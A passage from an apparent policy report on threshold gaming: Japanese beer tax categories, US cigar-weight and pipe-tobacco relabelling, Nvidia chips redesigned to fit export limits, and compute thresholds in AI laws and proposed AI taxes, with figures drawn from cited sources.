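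Suntory then changed the recipe of its bestseller, the third beer Kinmugi, so that it would qualify as beer, according to Vino Joy's *Japan is set to unify taxes for three different types of beer* (2026). Asahi, Kirin and Sapporo also moved their third beers Clear Asahi, Honkirin and Mugi to Hop into the beer category, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Beer makers prep for battle as Japan unifies liquor taxes* (2026). Suntory priced the new Kinmugi below its rivals' main beers, and two retail chains launched cheap beers of their own. Companies could now meet the continuing demand for cheap drinks without leaving out the malt.

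Beer had been recovering as the tax gap narrowed, and made up 57.8% of sales in the first half of 2026, up 2.1 percentage points on a year earlier (Jiji Press, *Japan Jan.-June Beer, Quasi-Beer Sales Down for 4th Year in Row*, 2026). In October, the first month of the single rate, the four big brewers sold 22% more beer than a year before, 36% less happoshu and 85% less third beer (Jiji Press, *Tax Cut Boosts Beer Sales in Japan by 20 Pct in Oct*, 2026). These figures exaggerate how much people changed what they drink. Sales of Kirin's and Sapporo's flagship beers rose by only 8% and 3%, and Asahi's and Suntory's fell, so much of the 22% must be former third beers now classed as beer. Vinetur's *Las ventas de cerveza suben un 22% en Japón tras la reforma* (2026) also attributes part of the rise to reclassified drinks. Shoppers had also bought extra happoshu in September to beat the tax rise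 (Ziegler, *Japans Bierhersteller profitieren von Steuerreform trotz Kartellverdacht*, 2026), which would have lowered October's sales.

Three decades of new recipes did not make the drinks safer. According to the National Tax Agency, in December 2023 a typical beer and a typical third beer each had 5% alcohol, and a typical happoshu had 5.5%. From its figures, the duty works out to 3.6 yen per millilitre of pure alcohol in the beer and 2.4 yen in the happoshu. Malt has little to do with the harm that beer does, so brewers could remove it without reducing that harm.

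### The three-pound line for cigars

In April 2009, the US Congress raised federal tobacco taxes to help pay for children's health insurance. *Tobacco Taxes* (2012), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the rates.

| Product | Before April 2009 | From April 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | $19.50 per thousand | $50.33 per thousand |
| Small cigars | $1.83 per thousand | $50.33 per thousand |
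| Large cigars | 20.72% of the maker's price, up to $48.75 per thousand | 52.75% of the maker's price, up to $402.60 per thousand |
| Roll-your-own tobacco | $1.10 per pound | $24.78 per pound |
| Pipe tobacco | $1.10 per pound | $2.83 per pound |

Smokers had been using small cigars and roll-your-own tobacco as cheap substitutes for cigarettes, so Congress taxed all three at equivalent rates. This change made large cigars and pipe tobacco the cheaper alternatives.

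Small and large cigars differ legally only in weight. Small cigars weigh 3 pounds or less per thousand, or up to 1.36 grams each, and anything heavier is large. The tax on a small cigar is a fixed amount per cigar, while the tax on a large one is a percentage of the manufacturer's or importer's selling price. Since 2009 the two taxes have been equal at a selling price of $95.42 per thousand, or about 9.5 cents a cigar. Below that price, the tax is lower on a large cigar.

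GAO gives the example of cigars that their maker sells for $50 per thousand. Before 2009, the tax per thousand was $1.83 if they were classed as small and $10.36 if they were classed as large, so the maker had a good reason to keep them under 3 pounds per thousand. Afterwards, the tax was $50.33 if they were classed as small, which was more than their price, but only $26.38 if they were classed as large. If these cigars weighed 2.9 pounds per thousand, adding about 50 milligrams to each would cut the tax by $23.95 per thousand, or 48 cents on a pack of 20.

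Many small cigars already weighed close to 3 pounds per thousand, and manufacturers could add the remaining weight on the same machines by packing the tobacco more tightly. Some used heavier filters instead. For *Tobacco firms save $1 bn with kitty litter in cigars*, Bloomberg had one company's cigars tested, and the filters contained sepiolite, a clay also used in cat litter. Of the 22 companies that made small cigars in the year before the new tax structure, 12 either switched to large cigars or made more of them in the year after. A Treasury spokesman said this was legal, because the law doesn't specify how a cigar has to reach its weight.

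Sales of small cigars fell from about 430 million in January 2009 to 60 million in September 2011, while sales of large cigars rose from 411 million to over a billion. Including imports, annual sales of small cigars fell from 5.7 billion to 0.7 billion between the 2008 and 2013 fiscal years, and sales of large cigars rose from 5.8 billion to 12.4 billion, according to GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2014). Total cigar sales therefore rose 14%, despite a tax increase meant to discourage smoking.

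The large-cigar tax depends on price, so it also gave companies a reason to report low prices. Treasury officials told GAO that some manufacturers sold their cigars cheaply to an intermediary, paid tax on that price, and let the intermediary add a large markup. The average price that manufacturers and importers charged for large cigars fell from $244 to $189 per thousand after the tax rise. GAO treats this as evidence of such arrangements, but some of the fall must have come from billions of cheap cigars, previously sold as small cigars, entering the large-cigar category.

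### Cigarette tobacco under a pipe label

Manufacturers of roll-your-own tobacco could qualify for the lower tax on pipe tobacco without changing the product's weight. Federal law distinguishes the two by appearance, type, packaging and labeling, and sets no physical test. One company representative told GAO that she knew of no difference between her company's two products except the tax. Another company changed the cut of the tobacco but admitted that this made no real difference.

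In *Statement of Ronald J. Bernstein*, Bernstein (2014) showed a Senate committee a bag on which its manufacturer had stuck a "pipe tobacco" label and taped over the words "makes approximately 500 cigarettes". He called the practice illegal. Bernstein had a stake in the matter because he ran Liggett, a cigarette manufacturer that was losing customers to these products, but GAO's interviews with the manufacturers support the basic account.

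Between the 2008 and 2013 fiscal years, annual sales of roll-your-own tobacco fell from 21.3 million pounds to 3.8 million, while sales of pipe tobacco rose from 5.2 million to 43.7 million. Combined sales grew by 79%, so relabeling can't account for all the increase. Some cigarette smokers probably switched too, because pipe tobacco had become a cheap way to make cigarettes. Shops installed machines that filled paper tubes with it, and GAO staff used one in Maryland to make 200 cigarettes in about eight minutes. The cigarettes cost $25, about half the price of a carton of discount cigarettes nearby.

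The Treasury tried to separate the two kinds of tobacco. In June 2009 it required packages to carry the words "pipe tobacco" wherever the brand name appeared, but sales kept shifting. In 2010 and 2011 it asked for comments on physical tests, such as moisture or the width of the cut. Tobacco companies disagreed about which test to use, and some pointed out that customers could grind a wide cut into a finer one at home. By March 2012 the Treasury had not proposed a standard. It had also ruled that shops with cigarette machines were manufacturers, but a court blocked the ruling while a maker of the machines challenged it.

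GAO estimated that between April 2009 and September 2011 the switch to large cigars cost the government $360 million to $559 million in tax, and the switch to pipe tobacco $255 million to $492 million, for a combined loss of $615 million to $1.1 billion. It projected sales from earlier trends, lowered the projections to allow for people buying less at higher prices, and compared the tax those sales would have raised with the tax the government collected.

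Later estimates are hard to reconcile. In 2014, GAO estimated the revenue loss through February 2014 at $2.6 billion to $3.7 billion. GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2019) put the loss through September 2018 at $2.5 billion to $3.9 billion, almost the same range for a period four and a half years longer. The switching had not stopped, so GAO's assumptions must strongly affect the estimates, which are best read as a loss of a few billion dollars. By comparison, the government collected about $77 billion from all smoking tobacco between April 2009 and February 2014.

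Most of that money came from cigarettes, and Americans were smoking fewer of them, so the tax rise did not fail as a whole. But the products firms used to avoid the tax were no safer. A heavier cigar contains more tobacco or some clay, and the pipe tobacco was often the same tobacco as before. *Fiscal and Policy Implications of Selling Pipe Tobacco for Roll-Your-Own Cigarettes* points out that smokers who can switch to something cheaper have less reason to quit. At the time, cigars and pipe tobacco were also exempt from the federal ban on flavored cigarettes, and shops could sell cigars one at a time, which made them easier for young people to buy.

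### Why only one of the shifts ended

American companies moved much faster than Japanese ones. Small cigar sales fell from 5.9 billion in 2008 to 1.0 billion in 2010, according to Treasury figures in Bernstein's testimony. Four years after Suntory launched Hop's Nama, happoshu still had less than 14% of its market. Cigar makers only had to add a little weight and tobacco companies only had to change a label, while brewers had to invent a low-malt drink that people would keep buying. The tax saving was also larger in the United States, at nearly half the maker's price in GAO's example. In Japan, the lowest-malt happoshu saved at most 48.5 yen in tax per can, when a can of beer sold for 225 yen.

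Japan's government first responded within two years, far sooner than Congress. But it raised the duty on brewers' latest product and left a lower rate for another drink that tasted like beer, so it had to respond again. The shift ended only when the three rates became equal, 32 years after Hop's Nama. Brewers had nine years' notice of the equal rates, which gave them time to rework their brands.

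In the United States, the shift has not ended. Senator Dick Durbin introduced a bill to equalize the taxes in January 2013, and GAO had suggested the same for roll-your-own and pipe tobacco the year before. Congress had not acted by July 2025, according to GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2025). By the 2024 fiscal year, large cigars made up about 98% of cigar sales, up from about half in 2008. Roll-your-own tobacco's share of the combined market for roll-your-own and pipe tobacco had fallen from 78% to 5%.

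Some local governments have also adopted the weight threshold in their cigar laws. Officials interviewed for *We're building the plane while we're flying it* found it confusing and impractical, since inspectors don't carry scales into shops.

Congress could remove most of the tax incentive to make cigars heavier without redefining a cigar. If the tax on every large cigar were at least as high as the tax on a small one, adding weight would save no tax. GAO estimates that this would raise $374 million to $510 million over five years, assuming the affected cigars retail for an average of 12 cents. Taxing pipe tobacco at the roll-your-own rate would raise another $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. These changes may be harder to pass than Japan's because they would only raise taxes, while Japan's reform also cut the duty on brewers' main product.

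Equal rates remove the incentive only among the products they cover. E-cigarettes and nicotine pouches are still not subject to federal tobacco tax, although GAO could not tell how far they had replaced smoking products. In Japan, the tax on a can of chuhai, a fizzy drink usually made from spirits and fruit flavouring, has been 35 yen since October 2026, 19 yen less than on beer. In *ビール・発泡酒の酒税に関する要望書* (2025), the Brewers Association of Japan had already complained about the gap between beer and other drinks and asked for a further cut in beer duty.

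## Nvidia chips designed to fit US export limits

The US limits on selling AI chips to China are licensing rules, not taxes. An exporter needs a licence to sell a chip that exceeds a limit, and for most of the period since 2022 the government's default has been to refuse. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, still responded much as the drinks and cigar companies did. It made new versions of its chips that stayed within the limits, and redesigned them again when the government changed what it measured.

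### What the limits measure

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. Such chips typically work twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the TPP is the same whichever length the maker quotes.

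Link speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, in gigabytes per second (GB/s). It matters because developers train large models on hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly share results. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads from its own memory. It is especially important for inference, because a model rereads stored data about the conversation to generate each new word. Memory access is usually the bottleneck at that stage, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

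### Slower links in the A800 and H800

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which regulates exports, introduced the chip limits in October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau was concerned that advanced chips could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, military modernization and human rights abuses.

The rule restricted a chip only if it passed two thresholds at once. These were 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is a TPP of 4,800, and a link speed of 600 GB/s, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. A chip also passed the link-speed threshold if someone could program it to reach 600 GB/s, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

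A chipmaker therefore had to get under only one of the two limits. Nvidia reduced the link speed and left the processing performance above its threshold. The A100, its flagship at the time, had a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s, and Euronews (2022) reported that the version for China, the A800, had a link speed of 400 GB/s. Nvidia then made the H800 from the newer H100, cutting the link speed from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. According to Zhao and colleagues, Nvidia also reduced the H800's performance on 64-bit numbers, which scientific computing needs but AI training hardly uses.

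Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. In *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*, a spokesperson called the A800 and H800 fully compliant but would not say how the H800 differed from the H100.

Nvidia said the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, so the company either started before the government published the rule or needed only a few weeks. British drinks companies, by contrast, used most of their two years' notice to change their recipes. Nvidia also had a lot of money at stake. Fortune (2023) reports that in August 2022 Nvidia expected $400 million in quarterly sales from its business in China.

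### What DeepSeek did with the H800

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which it released in December 2024. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it cost $5.576 million. The full cost of developing the model was much higher, because this figure excludes earlier research and test runs. DeepSeek rated V3 as comparable to the leading closed models of the time.

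The model consists of many small networks called experts, and each token (a word or part of a word) uses only a few of them, which saves a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues put the training compute at about 250 billion floating-point operations (FLOP) per token, a tenth of the figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

But the experts are on different chips, so the design also requires the chips to exchange a great deal of data. In V3, communication would have taken about as long as the calculation itself. DeepSeek reduced the delay in several ways:

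- It scheduled the work so that chips sent data for one batch while calculating another, which hid most of the communication time.
- It fitted each machine of eight chips with eight fast network cards, to make up for the slower links inside.
- It limited the number of machines that each token could reach. A token uses eight of 256 experts, which could be on eight different machines. DeepSeek allowed at most four, which halved the maximum traffic between machines.
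- It used 8-bit numbers for most of the calculation and for some of the data the chips exchanged. In its tests, this changed the training error by less than 0.25%.

DeepSeek also avoided a common way of splitting work between chips that is inefficient when links are slow. Some of these measures, especially the 8-bit numbers, would have been worthwhile on any chip. The workarounds also left less capacity for computation, since up to 20 of each chip's processing units handled communication during training.

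The chips were also useful after training. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek runs V3 and its reasoning model R1 on H800s, using groups of 32 chips to process users' prompts and groups of 144 to generate the answers.

The H800 looks more like gaming than redesign by the definition used for taxes. Its link speed was 56% lower than the H100's, but its ability to train a strong model seems to have fallen much less. Nobody can say exactly how much the slower links hindered training, because DeepSeek never trained the same model on H100s. DeepSeek's account also comes from the engineers who worked around the slower links, and they had reason to be proud of their solution.

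The export controls did hold DeepSeek back in another way. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 chips but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000. A shortage of chips may have limited the company more than the slower links between them did.

### The 2023 limits and the H20

A year after the first rule, the government dropped link speed from the test for which chips to restrict. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips the first rule did not cover were nearly as good for training AI as the restricted ones. The A800 and H800 were still above the old processing threshold, so the new rule restricted both.

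The bureau also added limits on performance density, to ["preempt future workarounds"](Bureau of Industry and Security).

 Without them, a buyer could get around a limit on each chip's TPP by purchasing more, smaller chips. Suppose a maker splits a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres into three equal parts. Each part has a TPP of only 1,600, but its density is still 6, the same as the original's. For chips meant for data centres, the treatment of exports to China became:

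| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence needed, refusal presumed |
| 1,600 to 4,799 | 5.92 or more | licence needed, refusal presumed |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | 1.6 to 5.91 | notice to the government, 25-day review |
| 1,600 to 2,399 | 3.2 to 5.91 | notice to the government, 25-day review |
| all other chips | | no restriction under this rule |

The notice requirement let officials examine chips just below the main limits, where they could expect redesigned products to appear.

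Nvidia's next chips for China were the H20, for data centres, and the RTX 4090D, for gaming. Gaming chips faced a looser limit, because the rule exempted any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker had not designed or marketed for data centres. As with American pipe tobacco, the limit that applied depended partly on how a company marketed its product.

Unlike the A800 and H800, the H20 had reduced processing performance. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* describes the H200 as six times as powerful as the H20. If that refers to TPP, the H20's TPP would be roughly 2,600, or just under 2,400 if the true ratio is 6.6. Nvidia therefore probably aimed for the 2,400 threshold. A chip just below that threshold avoids the notice requirement only if its density is under 3.2, which takes about 750 square millimetres of silicon. The rule in effect gave makers an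 incentive to put less computing power on a large chip.

The 2023 limits covered neither link speed nor memory bandwidth, so a maker could keep both high while cutting processing performance. Such a chip should lose less of its value for inference than for training. Fast links also help with inference on models like V3. Zhao and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of 67 tokens per second for each user on DeepSeek's network, compared with about 1,200 on a newer Nvidia system with links 18 times as fast.

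### From refusal to a 25% charge

The H20 stayed under the published limits, but the US government still halted its sale to China in April 2025, then reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the government, JD Supra reports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent months lobbying for this. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued that controls should change with technology and that the sales would strengthen the American technology industry, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

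The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect in January. Under it, officials consider each license application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

| Chip | Limit it had to meet | Its own figure | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | link speed below 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | A100 had 600 GB/s |
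| H800 | link speed below 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | H100 had 900 GB/s |
| H20 | TPP below 2,400, with density below 3.2 | TPP about a sixth of the H200's | less processing performance |
| H200 | TPP below 21,000, memory below 6,500 GB/s | 15,832 and 4,800 GB/s | none |
| AMD MI325X | TPP below 21,000, memory below 6,500 GB/s | 20,800 and 6,000 GB/s | none |

The MI325X, made by Nvidia's rival AMD, is only 1% below the processing limit, but this is not bunching. The chip was already on sale, and the rule lists it as an example of what the limits allow, so the government probably set the limit to fit the chip. A researcher who looked only at the specifications could easily conclude that AMD had designed the chip to fit the limit.

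The January rule also makes it very hard to design a chip specifically for China. A chip qualifies only if it was commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. Shipments to China can be no more than half of shipments to American customers, so a chip with no American buyers can't be shipped to China at all. Exporters must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. Europe's carmakers faced no comparable check when they declared their own emission figures.

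Few H200s reached China at first. By May 2026 the US government had approved exports of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, but the records marked them as not shipped (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

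Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October, but in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume. It gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). China had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was making "major changes in our marketplace".

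### Counting whole data centres

A Chinese company can also avoid the limits on chips by renting computing power in another country. A commenter on the 2022 rule warned of this, and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in 2023 that it shared the concern. It did not restrict the practice until 19 November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule brings remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

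The rule requires a licence for advanced chips that an exporter knows will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 758 H200s, compared with the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, to prevent operators from dividing the work among several sites. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advises operators to assess whether their sites count as linked and whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers. Companies may therefore respond by reorganizing their data centres, without any change to the chips.

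### What carries over to a levy

A ban works like an infinite tax on every chip above the limit, so a chipmaker must redesign those chips to meet the limit or stop selling them in that market. Nvidia's redesigned chips therefore show only that redesign cost the company less than losing its Chinese customers would have. A modest levy would put much less money at stake.

Nvidia might have produced the A800 even under a modest levy, because the A100 was exactly at the link-speed limit and Nvidia could slow the links without reducing processing performance. A moderate levy is less likely to have led to the H20. A buyer would need about six H20s to match the processing performance of one H200, so most buyers would probably rather pay the charge on the better chip. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales under the 25% charge are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence because the January rule gave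 Nvidia no opportunity to offer a new design instead.

The speed of Nvidia's response is more likely to carry over to levies. Nvidia was producing the A800 no later than a few weeks after the 2022 rule, while the government took a year to close the gap in the rule. A tax authority that revised its threshold only every few years would fall further behind.

The 2022 rule covered only chips that reached both of its thresholds, so a chip could escape it by staying below either one. A levy that applied only to training runs above both a compute threshold and a spending threshold would have the same weakness, because a developer could stay below whichever cost less to avoid. Measuring one attribute also leaves companies free to increase others, as the 2023 limits did with memory bandwidth. A levy on training compute would most obviously leave developers free to use more inference compute.

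## Compute thresholds in AI laws and tax bills

No government seems to tax AI training by the amount of compute it uses, but several laws contain compute thresholds that a levy could use. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations of training compute, and California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. Companies that exceed these thresholds must meet testing, reporting and publication requirements. In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed several new charges on AI companies. One, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, uses a training-compute threshold and would take half of a company's shares.

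### What crossing each line costs

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set an early compute threshold. It required developers to tell the US government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them from August 2026 with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also apply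 the label to a model below the threshold, so a developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may still face the duties.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model it releases and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Only these large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation.

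New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same compute threshold and revenue test but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

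The New York law also contains the closest thing to an existing compute levy. Large developers above both thresholds must share the cost of the state office that administers the law. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million a year.

These sums are small next to the cost of training. DeepSeek put the rental cost of training V3, which took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at $5.576 million. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $150 million. A developer that wanted to use 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to give up a third of its training compute to avoid some reports and perhaps $2 million a year. One that wanted 1.01 × 10²⁶ might well trim the last 1%, because small departures from the ideal amount of compute do little harm. The present laws should therefore produce at most a narrow cluster just below 10²⁶.

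The thresholds also differ in what they count.

| Law or bill | Threshold | Fine-tuning | Synthetic data | Inference for users | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10²⁶ | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | counted | counted | not counted | in force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | counted | not mentioned | not mentioned | in force |
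| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | counted | not mentioned | not mentioned | starts 1 January 2027 |
| Sanders's tax bill | 10²⁵ | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | introduced June 2026 |

California and New York add up the compute used for the original training run, fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes. Their definitions don't specify whether to include the compute used to produce synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. The preamble to the EU's AI Act explicitly includes that compute.

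Congress may override the thresholds in state laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override them.

### A tax of half the company

Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, went to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June 2026 (FastDemocracy, *S 4825*, 2026). A company would pay the tax by issuing new shares to the US Treasury until it owned 50% of the company. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million. If it was worth $10 billion, its existing owners would lose $5 billion. Whenever the company later issued shares, including to staff, it would owe the Treasury an equal number.

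The bill applies to any company that earns more than $200 million a year from activities related to AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or "AI services". "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations. The bill covers many more companies than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, although *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes it as a one-time tax on those three.

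The receipts test creates a large notch. Suppose that a company's value is a fixed multiple of its AI receipts. At $200 million in receipts, its owners keep the whole company. At $300 million, they keep half of a company worth 1.5 times as much, so their stake is worth 75% of what it was at $200 million. They break even only at $400 million, so the bunching window covers every company planning receipts between $200 million and $400 million, if holding receipts down doesn't hurt the owners in other ways.

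This calculation overstates the temptation for fast-growing companies, because investors value them for what they will earn later. A company that expects $2 billion in three years gains little by staying at $200 million. The notch would matter more to a robotics company growing at 5% a year. Companies could not avoid the tax by splitting into smaller ones, since the bill adds up receipts across businesses under common control. A company with other lines of business would have to separate its AI business within 90 days, and the tax would then fall only on that part. The company would therefore have a reason to argue that as much of its work as possible is unrelated to AI.

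The compute threshold would affect far fewer companies. A developer that runs its own large data centres is covered however small its models are. The threshold matters to a company that earns over $200 million from AI models but is not involved in data centres, AI hardware or robots. Training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 10²⁵ could save that company half of its equity, so it would accept a much worse model to stay below the threshold. Since distributing a model also counts, a company that sells access to other people's models could drop the largest ones.

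Like the 2022 chip rule, this part of the bill applies only above two thresholds at once. But every year the Treasury Secretary, working with the Commerce Secretary, would have to adjust the compute threshold for improvements in training methods, so that it stayed equivalent to 10²⁵ operations at the time of enactment. If developers learned to get the same results from a third of the compute, the threshold would presumably fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁴. An unchanged model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 would then be below the threshold one year and above it the next.

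This makes bunching riskier, because a developer that aims just under the line may be exempt for only a year. It also makes the tax hard to predict, because there is no agreed way to measure training efficiency. Half a company could depend on the official estimate. The bill also does not explain how to count fine-tuning, synthetic data or inference. With billions of dollars at stake, companies would contest each of these in court, as the Japanese brewer did over its third beer.

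### Charges on tokens, electricity and receipts

The other 2026 proposals do not use training compute. Representative Greg Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on 6 August. It would tax AI companies on the value of the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever produces the higher tax. According to Osmonbekov, the rates start at 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue when unemployment is 5% or less, and rise with unemployment.

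At these starting rates, a company with $1 billion of AI revenue would owe $30 million under the revenue tax. The token tax would exceed that only if the company's tokens were worth more than $1.5 billion. One of the sponsors said in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog that they chose the higher of the two taxes so that companies could not escape by changing what counts as a token. This precaution is sensible, given that cigar makers had to get around only one definition.

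The tax is proportional, so it creates no notch in the size of a model, and no single company can hold down the unemployment rate. A notch could still arise from how the law defines a big AI company. If a law exempted companies with less than $100 million of revenue and taxed larger ones on all their revenue, crossing that line would cost a company $3 million.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to tax. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, explains that the company deploying such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. The tax would then depend on the company's purpose, which an inspector cannot see. A company could run the same software and describe it as a way to help staff do more, much as tobacco companies sold cigarette tobacco as pipe tobacco.

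Representative Andrea Salinas's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* has the clearest notch among these bills. It charges 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on all electricity used by any data centre with a rated capacity or peak load above 1 megawatt. A site that draws a constant 1.1 megawatts uses 1,100 × 8,760 = 9,636,000 kilowatt-hours a year and owes $96,360, while a 1.0-megawatt site owes nothing.

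Dropping the last 0.1 megawatt is worthwhile only if that capacity earns less than the tax. If each megawatt brings in a pre-tax profit of $1 million a year, shrinking to the threshold makes sense only for data centres of just under 1.1 megawatts or less. Splitting a site would be more profitable than shrinking it. A 2-megawatt data centre at full load owes $175,200 a year, while two separate 1-megawatt facilities owe nothing, and the bill has no rule for adding up neighbouring sites. The Jerusalem families with two small flats used the same strategy. Sanders's bill avoids the splitting problem by treating adjacent or connected sites under common control as one data centre.

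None of this would affect frontier training much, because the largest sites are hundreds of times bigger than the threshold. Above the threshold, the tax is a small charge on electricity. If each of DeepSeek's chips drew 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment, training V3 would have used about 3.9 million kilowatt-hours. The tax would have been $39,000, or 0.7% of the reported rental cost.

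Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. That implies a tax on 176 billion kilowatt-hours, the amount Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all US data centres used in 2023. The forecast therefore seems to include no adjustment for exempt sites or for growth since 2023, and growth probably matters far more.

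Senator Ron Wyden's plan appeared in August as the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*. It would end several tax breaks for new data centres and charge their operators a "low single-digit" percentage of gross receipts. The staff planned to publish draft legislation in the autumn. Three of its provisions would create notches:

- Small local operators are exempt unless they sell to a hyperscaler, one of the giant cloud companies. At a 2% rate, an operator with $20 million of receipts could owe $400,000 a year for accepting one such customer.
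- All but the largest companies get relief for assets they had in service before 2024. If a fifth of a data centre's assets are that old, its tax falls by a fifth. If "largest" meant more than $25 billion of data centre assets, a figure the staff suggest for another rule, an operator with $10 billion of receipts would lose $40 million a year in relief by crossing that line.
- A stricter way of calculating receipts applies when a customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on data centre services uses more than half of a site. Sites would have a reason to keep such customers at or just under one half, as Pakistani taxpayers did with their self-employment income.

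The stricter calculation is a defence against gaming. A company that runs its own models in its own data centres has no sales to tax, so officials would calculate a minimum from its costs plus a profit margin. The staff also plan to tax data centres in space that serve American customers, but have not decided how to treat ordinary foreign ones. According to Leddy, Tax Foundation analysts warned that ending the tax breaks could push investment abroad.

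Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in late September. It would require the companies that benefit most from AI to invest in American workers and set up a trust fund for workers and communities, according to *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, 2026). How companies redesigned their products in response would depend on how officials measured that benefit. A test based on AI revenue would encourage companies to bundle AI with other products, while a test based on total profits would be harder to avoid by changing a product.

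### Whether models already stop short of the lines

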